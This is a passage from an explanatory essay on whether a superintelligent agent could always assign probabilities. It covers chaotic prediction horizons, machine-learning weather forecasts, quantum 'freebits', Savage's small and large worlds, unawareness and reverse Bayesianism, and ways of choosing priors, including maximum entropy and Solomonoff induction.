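If the agent makes its measurement a million times more precise, the prediction horizon grows by ln(1,000,000)/λ, or about 13.8/λ, however precise the measurement was before. This is the time the error takes to double about 20 times. If errors double every day, each millionfold improvement extends the horizon by about 20 days.

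A simple example is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops any whole-number part, and repeats. Starting from 0.3, the rule gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and so on. Two numbers that start 0.001 apart are 0.002 apart after one step and 0.512 apart after nine. An agent that knows the starting number to within 0.001 can therefore predict the later numbers for only about nine steps, and one that knows it to within a billionth can do so for about 29. The rule is deterministic and the agent already knows it perfectly, so more thinking would not help.

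### When chaos leaves known odds

The agent can still assign probabilities when it can no longer predict the number. Suppose it knows only that the starting number lies between 0 and 1/1,024, and considers all values in that interval equally likely. Ten doublings stretch the interval to cover the whole range from 0 to 1, so the number is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, and the chance that it is above 0.5 is one half.

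A different prior makes surprisingly little difference. Another agent might consider values near the top of the interval three times as likely as values near the bottom, with a steady rise between them. This agent gives the upper half a probability of 0.625 after ten steps, but 0.504 after fifteen. The two agents come to agree without gathering any evidence, because doubling spreads out any smooth distribution they start with. (An agent certain that the number is exactly 0 would still disagree, since doubling 0 gives 0.) Similarly, a roulette outcome is so sensitive to the croupier's push that almost any reasonable opinion about the push's strength leads to the same odds for red.

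Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of relatively simple chaotic systems are predictable even when the details are not. If these statistics are also stable over time (stationary chaos), an agent that knows them faces only risk. But in non-stationary chaos the statistics change unpredictably, and in multistable chaos a system can settle into quite different patterns of behaviour depending on how it starts. They argue that even a superintelligence could not reliably predict the statistics in these cases, although it might find patterns that humans have missed.

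Imagine that the farmer's valley has a dry regime, in which 20% of harvest weeks bring a storm, and a wet regime, in which 60% do. Differences too small to measure determine which regime the valley is about to enter. If q is the probability that it enters the wet regime, the probability of a storm is 0.2 + 0.4q, and the farmer should harvest today if q is greater than about 0.61. If the regimes alternate often, the farmer can estimate q from how often each has occurred in a long record, and so faces risk. If the valley has been dry for as long as anyone has kept records, the farmer can't get q this way, no matter how many storms the record includes.

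The farmer could instead try to calculate q from physics, by working out which starting conditions lead to which regime and how likely each condition is. But the smoothing that helped the agents in the doubling example may not happen here. If most of the conditions on one side of some boundary lead to the wet regime, people with different priors about which side the valley is on will get different values of q, and these values will not converge over time. Unpredictable statistics therefore remove one way of getting a probability everyone can agree on, but they do not prove that an agent has no probability at all.

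### How far ahead weather is predictable

Weather is the standard example of chaos. Heninger and Johnson wrote in 2023 that weather simulations become useless after about ten days, when they do worse than a guess based on the local climate. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) reviews several longer estimates and adds another, though the figures measure different things.

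| Range | What it measures |
|---|---|
| About 10 days | When simulations do worse than historical averages, according to Heninger and Johnson |
| About 2 weeks | The traditional limit, extrapolated from a 1966 finding that errors doubled every five days |
| About 15 days | Skill in the middle latitudes if starting errors were ten times smaller than today's |
| 17 days, or over 20 in the tropics | When errors level off in detailed simulations that start almost identically |
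| About 23 days | Skill of forecasts that combine many simulations |
| 27.5 days | Useful skill from starting conditions that Vonich and Hakim fitted in hindsight |

The traditional limit is stricter than the horizon formula suggests, because small errors in the atmosphere are thought to grow faster than large ones. Suppose an error takes five days to spread from features 1,000 km across to features 2,000 km across, three days to spread from 500 km to 1,000 km, and so on, with each step taking 60% as long as the next larger one. Even an error that began at an arbitrarily small scale would then reach 2,000 km within 5 + 3 + 1.8 + … = 5/(1 − 0.6) = 12.5 days. Better instruments would extend the horizon toward 12.5 days but never past it. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, call this the "real" butterfly effect, as opposed to the constant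 growth rate of simpler chaotic systems.

Vonich and Hakim tested the limit on past weather with GraphCast, a machine-learning model from Google DeepMind. They ran forecasts from 732 starting times, two on each day of 2020, and compared each forecast with the recorded weather of the next two weeks. They then adjusted the starting conditions slightly to reduce the error, and repeated the process many times. The adjustments reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the dates, they fitted the starting conditions to 32 days of recorded weather, using higher numerical precision. These forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days and showed statistically significant skill for 33.

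The adjustments were about as large as typical errors in measured starting conditions, but nobody could have chosen them at the time, because the method uses the later weather to find them. Part of the gain came from correcting GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, a model with a different design, the error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast.

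Vonich and Hakim conclude that large-scale weather is probably predictable for at least 30 days in principle, and that small-scale errors may affect it only weakly. However, starting conditions chosen in hindsight can encode the outcome the model has to reach. Vonich and Hakim partly address this concern by noting that the fitted inputs contain only about 1.6% as many numbers as the longest stretch of weather they had to reproduce, and that the average adjustment strengthened a tropical circulation that other evidence suggests the weather records underestimate. But GraphCast also lacks the rapid early growth of small errors, so it is poorly suited to testing whether such growth limits forecasts of the real atmosphere.

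Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the missing growth to training data that leave out fast, small-scale processes. Pangu-Weather has four versions, with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. In the one-hour version, the growth of small errors much more closely resembled that in physics-based simulations, but forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour version. Running a model 24 times as often also gives its own errors more chances to accumulate, so this comparison does not isolate the cause.

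The team also experimented with Lorenz 96, a toy atmosphere of 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on the slow variables alone mostly lacked the butterfly effect, even at the finest time step. When the time steps were also coarse, such a network forecast the slow variables about seven times as accurately as one trained on complete data, and its errors grew about one eighth as fast. By the horizon formula, dividing the error growth rate λ by eight makes the forecast horizon eight times as long. A superintelligence might therefore gain more from finding the right coarse description of a system than from measuring it more finely.

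How fast errors grow also affects the probabilities in a forecast. Forecasters commonly estimate the chance of a storm by running a model many times with slight variations and counting how often a storm occurs. If the runs diverge too slowly, they agree too much, and the probabilities are too close to 0 or 1. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI models designed for this purpose with the physics-based system of the European weather centre, using 50 five-day runs of each. In all four, differences between runs spread to larger scales as they should. But one model, NeuralGCM-ENS, began with unusually small differences at scales of around 400 km, and these did not show the rapid growth that theory predicts. The other three began with differences already about as large as they could get, so the test is less informative about them.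 The comparison is also limited to runs from a single start date in June 2021.

Forecasters can detect when their probabilities are wrong because they make thousands of forecasts. If storms follow only 20% of the forecasts that gave them a 30% chance, they can lower the probability in similar forecasts. Beyond the prediction horizon, the agent can use the historical frequency of storms at that time of year. It still faces risk rather than uncertainty, as long as the climate is stable enough for past frequencies to apply.

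### Quantum chance

In quantum mechanics, some outcomes cannot be predicted even after a perfect measurement, but the theory gives their probabilities. A radioactive atom with a half-life of ten minutes has a probability of 1 − 2^(−5/10), or about 29%, of decaying in the next five minutes. On the standard account, an atom about to decay is no different from one that will last for hours. A theorem by the physicist John Bell, together with experiments on pairs of particles, rules out hidden properties that would fix all quantum outcomes in advance, unless one gives up a mild assumption, such as that no influence can travel faster than light.

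Chaos can amplify this chance until it matters in everyday life. An uncertainty the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to about a metre after 33 doublings. Heninger and Johnson take this as proof that some large-scale motion is unpredictable for any intelligence. But an agent that knew a system's quantum state and had enough computing power could still calculate the probability of every outcome, including those amplified by chaos, so this unpredictability is not by itself an argument for Knightian uncertainty.

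### Aaronson's proposal

That calculation starts from a known quantum state. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson, 2013), a paper about free will, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers what would follow if some states were unknown and had no probabilities either. He doubts that we would call a choice free if an outsider could calculate its exact probability, so he looks for events in nature whose probabilities no outsider could know.

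His candidates involve qubits, the basic units of quantum information. Measuring a qubit gives 0 or 1, with probabilities that depend on its state. Suppose a qubit will give 1 with a probability p that the agent does not know. Measuring the qubit gives the agent a single 0 or 1 and disturbs its state. The agent could estimate p to within a couple of percentage points by measuring a thousand copies, but by the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, no process can copy an arbitrary unknown state.

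The agent could also work out the odds from the qubit's past if it came from a device whose design is familiar. Aaronson calls a qubit a "freebit" if no large-scale fact about the past would have let anyone work out its probabilities without disturbing it. A freebit's state would have to trace back to the initial conditions of the universe, for which physics has no agreed probability distribution. One possible source is the radiation left over from the Big Bang, some of which has not interacted with matter since the universe was about 380,000 years old. If a photon from this radiation struck a person's brain and chaos in the brain amplified the effect, it could change a decision in a way that had no knowable odds. Aaronson claims only that known physics leaves open whether this happens.

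One physical objection is that the early universe appears to have been in an essentially random state, which would give its leftover photons ordinary probabilities. Aaronson answers that this ignores quantum gravity, and that nobody knows what patterns the initial state contained once gravity is included. A reader commenting on *Quotes and Notes* (2013), a summary by the blogger shminux, raised another objection, that the brain's ordinary thermal noise would drown out any freebits. Aaronson replied there that this depends on whether the brain treats everything microscopic as noise with fixed odds, which biologists have not yet established.

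It also seems that freebits should affect the weather as much as the brain. Aaronson responds that the brain is balanced between order and chaos, whereas the weather is far more chaotic. His answer may weaken the proposal as a general source of Knightian uncertainty. In a thoroughly chaotic system with plenty of ordinary noise, a freebit might change which day a storm arrives but would hardly alter how often storms occur.

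Other critics accept the physics but deny that it leaves an agent without probabilities. A reader of *Quotes and Notes* asked why a superintelligence would not treat all states of the qubit as equally likely. Aaronson asked how it would know that this was the right distribution, since rational people can disagree about which possibilities to treat as equal. The error could also add up over many qubits. If the true probability of measuring a one is 0.55 and the agent assumes 0.5, the difference matters little for one measurement. Over 1,000 such qubits, the agent expects about 500 ones when it should expect 550, a gap of more than three standard deviations. The reader replied that the symmetry among a single qubit's possible states is enough to fix the distribution, and that results from unrelated qubits would give no reason to change it.

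Yudkowsky objected in the same discussion that probability describes an agent's state of mind, and that Knightian uncertainty is just confusion about one's own probabilities. He argued that an agent must still turn this uncertainty into betting odds, or its choices will be inconsistent. Aaronson rejects the assumption behind such arguments that a rational agent must accept one side of every bet. He said that if forced to bet, he would pick a number using the same methods as anyone else, but he denies that every rational person would pick the same number, as they would for a radioactive atom. Their disagreement depends partly on how probability is interpreted. A superintelligence could have a credence about a freebit, and so would face risk on the subjective interpretation, but on the objective interpretation it would face uncertainty, because no evidence available to it would reveal the chance.

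Aaronson says the proposal would be false if people turned out to be as predictable as comets, or if the brain did not amplify quantum effects on a reasonable timescale. Evidence for it is harder to imagine, because someone can always say that a better theory would supply the missing probabilities. For now, the proposal is a reason to doubt that physics guarantees a probability for everything, but a weak reason to expect that a superintelligence would often run into events without one.

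### Steering instead of predicting

An agent usually wants to bring about some outcome, and it may not need a long-range forecast to do so. A good pinball player cannot predict where the ball will be after ten bounces, but keeps it in parts of the table where the flippers can control it.

Chaotic systems are hard to predict because they are sensitive to small causes, but the same sensitivity lets an agent steer them with small nudges. In the doubling example, the sequence that alternates between 1/3 and 2/3 repeats forever if nothing disturbs it, but any small error grows until the pattern is lost. Suppose the agent measures the number to within 0.001 before every step and nudges it towards the pattern. The remaining error of at most 0.001 doubles to at most 0.002 in the next step, and a nudge of no more than 0.003 then brings it back within 0.001. The agent can maintain the pattern indefinitely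 this way, even though it could not predict the undisturbed number more than about nine steps ahead.

To steer the system, the agent must know the rule that governs it, measure it continually and respond before errors outgrow the available nudges. If the agent loses contact with the system, the number soon drifts away again. Other agents may also resist, and if they react more quickly, they can sometimes cancel a subtle influence with much cruder methods. No comparable nudges yet exist for the world's weather, and one-off events such as a war offer few chances to correct a mistake.

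Where steering is impossible, the agent can look for a plan that works under most of the probabilities it considers plausible. Suppose the farmer without weather records can build a shelter and then wait, which is worth 80 after the cost of the shelter, whether or not there is a storm. Harvesting today is worth 60. Waiting without a shelter has an expected utility of 100 − 90p, where p is the probability of a storm, so it is better than the shelter only if p is below about 0.22. The farmer knows that p is between 0.2 and 0.6. Even at 0.2, waiting without a shelter is worth 82, so the farmer gives up at most 2 by building one.

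The farmer still does not know the probability of a storm, but now has little reason to care. A superintelligence would probably be much better than people at inventing such options, which could make many cases of ambiguity harmless without turning them into risk. These options protect only against dangers the agent has thought of, so a shelter built for storms would not save the crop from a fungus the farmer had never heard of.

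## Possibilities the agent has not thought of

Unawareness, as in the case of the unknown fungus, is harder to deal with than ambiguity because the agent cannot assign even a vague probability to a state that is missing from its list. Savage avoided this difficulty by restricting his theory to problems small enough for the agent to list every possible state.

### Small worlds

Savage explained the restriction with two proverbs. To "look before you leap" is to consider everything that might happen and decide in advance what to do in each case. To "cross that bridge when you come to it" is to leave some of those decisions for later. *Making decisions in large worlds* defines a small world as one where it is always feasible to look before leaping, and a large world as one where the agent cannot make some decisions until they arise. Savage thought it ridiculous to treat every world as small,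 because that would mean choosing a detailed plan for the rest of one's life. He wrote that people cannot even plan a picnic or play chess that way. Later in the same book he tried other methods for large worlds, but most readers who know of that part consider it a failure.

A chess game and a picnic are hard to plan for different reasons. The rules of chess determine every position that can arise. There are 400 possible positions after each player has moved once, and the number soon exceeds what any computer could examine, but a player with unlimited time could list them all. Binmore counts games as small worlds almost by definition. No set of rules determines what might happen at a picnic. More computing power helps directly with chess, but it helps with the picnic only if the agent can think of the possibilities.

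In practice people reason about a small world, a simplified version of a larger one, as the farmer does by considering only storms and dry weeks. Savage found that this can distort probabilities even when nothing unforeseen happens. Suppose the farmer gives a storm a probability of 0.3 and can bet on either kind of weather to win a sack of grain. Storms ruin the neighbours' crops, so a sack is worth 2 units after a storm and 1 after a dry week. A bet on a storm is then worth 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, and a bet on a dry week 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. An observer who assumes the sack is worth the same in either weather will conclude that the farmer's probability for a storm is 0.6/1.3, or about 0.46. The farmer's bets can satisfy all of Savage's axioms, so checking them against the axioms would not reveal the mistake. Savage thought such distortions unlikely but could find no practical test for them.

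### How a prior is made

Most accounts of Bayesian reasoning start with a prior and derive later beliefs from it. Binmore reads Savage as recommending the reverse. The agent starts with gut feelings about the present, then imagines every body of evidence it might receive and asks what it would believe in each case. These judgments usually conflict, so it adjusts the ones it trusts least until they are all consistent. Binmore calls this process "massaging", and it produces the prior.

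Suppose the farmer's first guess is that a storm has a probability of 0.3. On reflection, the farmer would believe 0.8 if the barometer fell and 0.2 if it did not, and considers a fall as likely as not. These judgements conflict, because they imply a present probability of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. A farmer who trusts the barometer more than the first guess can raise the guess to 0.5. A farmer who trusts the first guess can keep it by lowering the probability of a fall to 1/6. The first option gives this prior:

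| Barometer | Storm | Dry week |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Does not fall | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If the barometer falls, the farmer applies Bayes' rule by discarding the bottom row and rescaling the top one, so the probability of a storm becomes 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The farmer had already decided to believe this if the barometer fell. On Binmore's reading, Bayes' rule is mere bookkeeping, which saves the agent from remembering every conclusion it reached in advance.

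Savage applied the method to himself. When the economist Maurice Allais showed him that his choices among a set of gambles were inconsistent, he revised them until they were consistent.

The work grows quickly with the amount of evidence. Thirty daily readings of the barometer have 2³⁰ possible sequences, more than a billion, and the farmer would need a considered opinion about each. A superintelligence might manage that, but the method also requires the agent to have thought of every kind of evidence beforehand. If grey leaves appear on the fourth day, and the farmer never asked what grey leaves would mean, the table has no row for them. The farmer can add one, but that creates a new prior instead of updating the old one.

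Binmore argues that such an event can also justify rethinking the old possibilities. An agent with limited computing power will sensibly explore likely events in more depth than barely possible ones. When one of the neglected events happens, the agent would be foolish not to think again, and it may reasonably change its mind about which of two familiar events is more probable. An agent that had examined everything in advance would have no reason to do this.

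### A catch-all for everything else

The agent can make its list of states complete by definition by adding one called "something else", and it can often estimate that state's probability. If something the farmer had not thought of has happened in one week out of every twenty, 0.05 is a reasonable estimate.

The farmer needs more than this probability to learn from evidence. Suppose grey leaves appear in one week in 1,000 when nothing unforeseen is happening. To update on grey leaves, the farmer must also know how often they appear when something else is happening. If that is also one week in 1,000, the probability of something else stays at 0.05. If it is every other week, the probability rises to 0.96. A specific hypothesis about a fungus could supply this frequency, but "something else" describes no mechanism from which the farmer could work it out.

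The agent also needs a utility for each act in the case where something it has not thought of happens. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø 2014) discusses a patient who must choose between an old medicine with familiar effects and a new one that did better in trials but might have side effects that nobody has imagined. Suppose success has utility 1 and failure has utility 0. If the old medicine succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise fails, its expected utility is 0.6. Suppose the new one succeeds 70% of the time, fails 25% of the time and has some unimagined effect the remaining 5% of the time. If that effect has utility x, the new medicine's expected utility is 0.7 + 0.05x, which is higher than 0.6 only if x is above −2. The patient could know that the chance of a surprise is exactly 5% and still not know whether x is above −2.

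Karni and Vierø show how to infer x from the patient's choices. Each medicine can lead to success, failure or "none of the above", which makes 3 × 3 = 9 states, four of them without unknowns. "None of the above" cannot be an ordinary outcome in Savage's theory, because the patient would then have to rank an act that delivers it in every state, which is impossible in those four. But the patient can value a promise to deliver, in any of the other five states, whatever new outcome turns up there. Karni and Vierø prove that preferences over such promises, if they satisfy certain axioms, determine a probability for every state and, up to the usual choice of scale, a utility for the unknown. An observer can also detect that the patient suspects the list of outcomes is incomplete. Someone who would rather bet on the new medicine succeeding than on the old one succeeding, but takes the old one, must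 have something besides success and failure in mind.

In this theory x expresses the patient's attitude to the unknown, such as fear or excitement. Because x describes how the patient is already disposed to choose, it cannot guide an agent that has not yet decided how to feel about the unknown. A machine could instead estimate x from the record of past surprises. That should work fairly well for medicines, where surprises are common and most have a limited effect. It works badly where rare surprises cause most of the harm. If 99 surprises in 100 each cause 1 unit of harm and the other causes 10,000, the average is about 101 units, but an agent that has seen only the smaller ones will estimate it at 1.

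The utility of an outcome the agent has not thought of sometimes doesn't affect which act is best. A meteorite that would destroy a farmer's crop whether or not it had been harvested lowers the value of harvesting and not harvesting equally. The difficulty arises when one act exposes the agent to more surprises than another, as taking a new medicine does, and as many acts of an inventive superintelligence presumably would.

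A rival model by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, which Karni and Vierø describe, does not require such a number. It has two unforeseen outcomes, one better than anything familiar and one worse. Any act that could bring an unfavourable surprise ranks below every act that is free of surprises. This rule is too cautious to apply generally, because the patient would refuse the new medicine however well it did in trials.

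### When the list grows

Binmore proposes that an agent that discovers a new possibility should keep its old probabilities and use them to set limits on the probabilities of new events. The lower limit for a new event (its inner measure) is the probability of the largest old event inside it. The upper limit (its outer measure) is the probability of the smallest old event that contains it.

Ellsberg's urn holds 10 red balls and 20 that are black or white. An agent's small world might contain only red, with probability 1/3, and not red, with probability 2/3, until the agent learns that the other balls come in two colours. The only event in the original small world that lies inside "white" is the impossible event, so white has a lower probability of 0. The smallest original event that contains white is "not red", so its upper probability is 2/3. Black has the same bounds.

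To evaluate bets, Binmore suggests an average of the two limits, either the ordinary (arithmetic) kind or the geometric kind. With equal weights, the geometric average is the square root of their product. Ellsberg's four bets then have these values:

| Bet | Wins on | Lower | Upper | Ordinary average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| K | black | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
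| L | black or white | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| M | red or white | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.58 |

The ordinary average makes the agent indifferent between J and K and between L and M. The geometric average reproduces the choices Ellsberg predicted, J over K and L over M. Binmore finds the geometric average more attractive, partly because Bayes' rule still works for updating the limits. But it implies that the agent would pay nothing for a bet on black, even though as many as 20 of the 30 balls may be black.

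The limits are much less informative about the fungus. If it can strike in any weather, the only old event that contains it is "storm or dry week", which is certain, so the probability of the fungus could be anything from 0 to 1. If the fungus would destroy the whole crop, waiting is worth anything from 0 to 73, while harvesting today is worth 60.

Under a rule that *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) derives from axioms, an agent who discovers a new outcome instead shrinks the probabilities of all the old states in the same proportion. If the farmer gives the fungus a probability of 0.1, the probability of a storm falls from 0.3 to 0.27 and that of a dry week from 0.7 to 0.63, so their ratio is still 3 to 7. The name fits because Bayes' rule would reverse this change, restoring the old probabilities if the farmer later ruled out the fungus.

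Reverse Bayesianism also applies when an agent discovers a link between familiar things that it had thought were unconnected. During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever but did not conceive of a connection, and Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from zero. Under reverse Bayesianism, the agent can shift some probability to the connection from the states it already considered possible.

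New acts change the state space differently, by splitting existing states. If the farmer invents a shelter, "storm" splits into storms the shelter would withstand and storms it would not. Their probabilities might be 0.2 and 0.1, but they must still add up to 0.3.

None of this determines how much probability the agent should give the fungus. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory does not determine the prior either. That is a fair defence of their theory, but it also means that the agent faces the problem of choosing a prior again after each discovery.

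Keeping the old ratios can also be wrong. Suppose the farmer had estimated how common storms are from how often crops failed. Learning that a fungus also destroys crops suggests that it caused some of those failures and that storms are rarer than the farmer thought, so their ratio to dry weeks should fall. If the fungus instead grows mainly in the damp air before a storm, finding it on a leaf makes a storm more likely. A defender of the rule can handle the second case by first adding the fungus to the possibilities without changing the old ratios, then updating on its presence. The first case is harder, because the mere idea of the fungus undermines the farmer's reason for the old ratio. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later extended the rule to discoveries that rule out some old states, but that does not help here, since both storms and dry weeks remain possible.

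### Naudé's claim and today's AI agents

Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that AI systems built to maximize expected utility are confined to small worlds and therefore pose little threat of pursuing goals that conflict with ours. In 2023, Naudé gave chatbots and search engines as examples of small worlds, and wrote that AI, unlike humans, still could not leave a problem until it arose and deal with it then.

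This claim described the systems of its time and does not fit the AI agents of 2026. These agents write and repair large programs and carry out long research tasks, and they meet many obstacles that neither they nor their developers listed beforehand. When a program fails for an unfamiliar reason, an agent can deal with the problem as it arises by reading the error message, thinking of possible causes, testing them and changing its plan.

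The theory's limits do not apply to these agents. Developers may train a model to maximize an average score, which resembles maximizing expected utility, but the trained model does not have to consult a table of states when it acts. The language model at the centre of a typical agent chooses its next step based on everything it has read so far, including unexpected information. This removes the reassurance about misalignment, at least so far as it rested on AI being stuck in small worlds.

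However, success in open-ended work does not show that these agents face only risk. A language model gives some probability to every possible continuation of a text, including any sentence about a fungus, but the probability that a text will mention a fungus is different from the probability that a fungus will destroy the crop. An agent can repair a program without having any probability for the fault it eventually finds, because it can keep looking after failed attempts. It cannot try again if the first event it did not foresee is fatal.

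### Possibilities that may resist listing

Townsend, Hunt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are the Futures Computable?* that the obstacle is deeper than the design of current systems. Writing about entrepreneurs who use AI, they divide Knightian uncertainty into four connected problems. In rough terms, these are actor ignorance (people do not know everything relevant), practical indeterminism (events are not determined in any way people can use), agentic novelty (people create new things) and competitive recursion (competitors react to one another's expectations). They argue that AI's skill at prediction helps only so far as it can deal with these problems, and that in some areas it is limited by computational irreducibility, which means that no shortcut reveals a process's result faster than running the process itself.

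Irreducibility limits prediction, but it differs from unawareness. Someone who cannot calculate the position of a chess game after 40 moves can still know every position it might reach. Novelty is closer to unawareness, because predicting an invention in full detail amounts to inventing it. A superintelligence might well anticipate most human inventions this way, but it would have more trouble with those of its equals or its own future inventions.

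The paper first appeared in December 2023, and before the final version was printed, Ramoglou, Schaefer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Artificial intelligence forces us to rethink Knightian uncertainty*. Their title suggests the opposite lesson, that AI should change how we understand the concept. There is at least one good reason to agree. If "unlistable" only means that human entrepreneurs cannot list something, the term describes those entrepreneurs as much as the future, and a better reasoner might list what they cannot. Weiser and von Krogh, in *Artificial intelligence and radical uncertainty*, suggest that AI can already help people do this by scanning their surroundings for relevant developments and combining ideas into new alternatives.

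Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman make the stronger claim that nobody can list certain possibilities beforehand. A screwdriver, for example, can turn a screw, open a tin of paint or wedge a door. Further uses depend on objects and purposes that may not exist yet, so a list of its uses has no obvious end.

An agent may be unable to find the relevant possibilities before it has to act, even though it could probably list them all in principle. A simple program could start printing every sequence of 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, and the full list would include every possibility that can be described in 20 of those words. Longer sequences could define words for things that nobody has named yet. But there are 10⁸⁰ sequences of 20 words, and nothing in the list would identify the few that matter.

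### What a more capable agent could list

A superintelligence would overlook fewer possibilities than people do. People are sometimes surprised by outcomes they knew about but forgot to consider, which Karni and Vierø distinguish from outcomes that nobody could have imagined. An agent with a reliable memory and plenty of time to check its plans would rarely overlook an outcome it knew about. It could also combine known mechanisms systematically. For example, if it knew how fungi spread and which crops they attack, it could plan for an unknown species of fungus.

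The agent could go further and use a class of hypotheses that covers every computable world, as Hutter's idealized agent does. Some program generates a world in which the fungus destroys the crop, so the fungus is among its hypotheses from the beginning. In principle, this removes unawareness of anything computable, but an agent with finite resources can examine only some of the programs. The rest have the same role as "something else", because the agent may know that they exist but not what they predict about grey leaves.

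Greater capability also creates possibilities. In Karni and Vierø's construction, a state specifies the outcome of every available act, so five acts with three possible outcomes each give 3⁵ = 243 states. If the agent invents ten more such acts, there are 3¹⁵ states, more than 14 million. Many of these will be impossible or too similar for the differences to matter, but the agent still adds possibilities as it invents new acts.

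Discoveries do not always reduce the number of things left to discover. In their later theory, Karni and Vierø let the probability of "none of the above" rise, fall or stay the same after each discovery. Mapping a new region of the Earth left fewer regions to explore. Finding the structure of DNA answered some questions in biology but raised many others, and biologists could reasonably have concluded that more remained unknown than anyone had thought. A superintelligence would make such discoveries much faster than people do. Whether it would run out of surprises depends on how much there is to find, which it could not know in advance.

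An agent can think of a possibility without knowing how probable it is. Binmore remarks that nobody would blame Isaac Newton for failing to consider that speeds close to that of light do not simply add up. A superintelligence in Newton's position might have considered it. If someone throws a ball forward at 20 metres per second from a carriage moving at 10, Newton's rule gives the ball a speed of 30 metres per second, and Einstein's rule gives a speed less than a billionth of a millimetre per second lower. No instrument of the time could have detected the difference. The agent could have written down Einstein's rule, along with countless others that match Newton's at low speeds, and its measurements would have fitted all of them equally well. It would have thought of the right answer, but it would still need some basis for deciding how much probability to give it.

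## Where the first probabilities would come from

An agent that has listed Einstein's rule and countless rivals that all fit its measurements still needs a prior over them, and consistency alone does not supply one. The agent could start from gut feelings and adjust them until they are consistent, as Binmore describes, but another agent with different feelings would reach a different prior without making any mistake. According to *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026), the establishment view among Bayesians is that rationality requires coherent credences and correct updating but places no limits on the starting point. If that view is wrong and reason alone determines the right prior, a superintelligence could work it out.

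### Insufficient reason and maximum entropy

The oldest way to derive a prior from reason is to assign equal probabilities, following the principle of insufficient reason. The resulting probabilities depend on how the agent describes the possibilities. Suppose a storm is 120 km from a farmer's valley and approaching at between 20 and 60 km per hour, so it will arrive in two to six hours. The farmer needs four hours to bring in the crop. If all speeds are equally likely, the chance that the storm arrives too soon is the chance that its speed is above 30 km per hour, which is 30/40 = 0.75. If all arrival times are equally likely, it is the chance that the storm arrives in two to four hours, which is 2/4 = 0.5. Speed and arrival time describe the same storm, and the farmer has no more reason to spread probability evenly over one than over the other.

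The description can also determine whether an agent learns from experience. Ellsberg's urn contains 20 balls that are each black or white. An agent might consider every number of white balls from 0 to 20 equally likely, or every way of colouring the 20 balls equally likely. Either way, the first of these balls it draws has a probability of 1/2 of being white. If the agent started with equal probabilities for the numbers and draws ten white balls in a row without putting them back, its probability that the next of the 20 is white rises to 11/12. If it started with equal probabilities for the colourings, the probability stays at 1/2, because the colour of one ball is then no evidence about another.

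In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed the more general principle that an agent should choose the probabilities with the highest entropy among those that fit what it knows, so that it assumes as little as possible beyond its evidence. The entropy of a set of probabilities, −Σ p log p, measures how evenly they are spread. If the agent knows only that a die has six faces, each face gets 1/6. If it also knows that the average roll is 4.5 instead of the usual 3.5, the probabilities of one to six become about 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.17, 0.24 and 0.35.

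Maximum entropy makes good use of partial information, but it does not solve the problem of the storm. A farmer who knows only a range would spread probability evenly over it, but must still choose between speed and time. Jaynes later proposed asking which changes to a problem should leave its solution the same. If the solution should not depend on whether the farmer works with speeds or times, or on the units, a natural choice is to spread probability evenly over the logarithm of the speed, because this also spreads it evenly over the logarithm of the time.

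| Quantity with an even spread | Chance that the storm arrives within four hours |
|---|---|
| Speed | 0.75 |
| Arrival time | 0.50 |
| Logarithm of either | 0.63 |

This works well when an agent knows which changes are irrelevant, but knowing that is already knowledge about the problem. A superintelligence would know how fast storms usually travel, so it would rarely need such principles in a case like this. It would need them for the probabilities it held before it had any records.

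### Solomonoff's prior

In 1964 Solomonoff proposed a prior over everything a computer could generate. Suppose the agent's observations form a string of 0s and 1s, such as a record of dry weeks and stormy ones. A universal machine is a computer that can run any program, and its programs are also strings of 0s and 1s. Imagine feeding it the results of fair coin tosses. The chance that the tosses spell out a particular program of length L is 2^(−L), so a program of 10 bits has a chance of 1 in 1,024 and one of 20 bits a chance of about one in a million. Solomonoff's prior probability for a string x is the chance that the machine's output begins with x:

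M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), with the sum running over all programs p whose output begins with x.

(The sum counts a program only up to the point where it has produced x, so no program counts twice.) The shortest program usually contributes most. Its length, K, is called the Kolmogorov complexity of what it generates, and its weight is 2^(−K). The prior therefore favours whatever has a short description. To predict the next symbol, the agent divides the probability of the longer string by that of the string so far, so the probability of a 1 after x is M(x1)/M(x). Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to less than 1, but the agent can rescale them.

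The case for this prior rests mainly on a theorem about its errors, which is easiest to see when a program of length K generates the whole record without any randomness. That program alone ensures that M never gives the record so far a probability below 2^(−K). The record's probability is also the product of the probabilities M gave to each symbol in turn. Whenever M gives the correct next symbol a probability of 1/2 or less, the product at least halves, so this can happen at most K times. If the program is 100 bits long, M will do no better than a coin toss on at most 100 symbols, however long the record. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* shows that the amounts by which the correct symbols' probabilities fall short of 1 add up to at most K ln 2, or about 69 for a 100-bit program.

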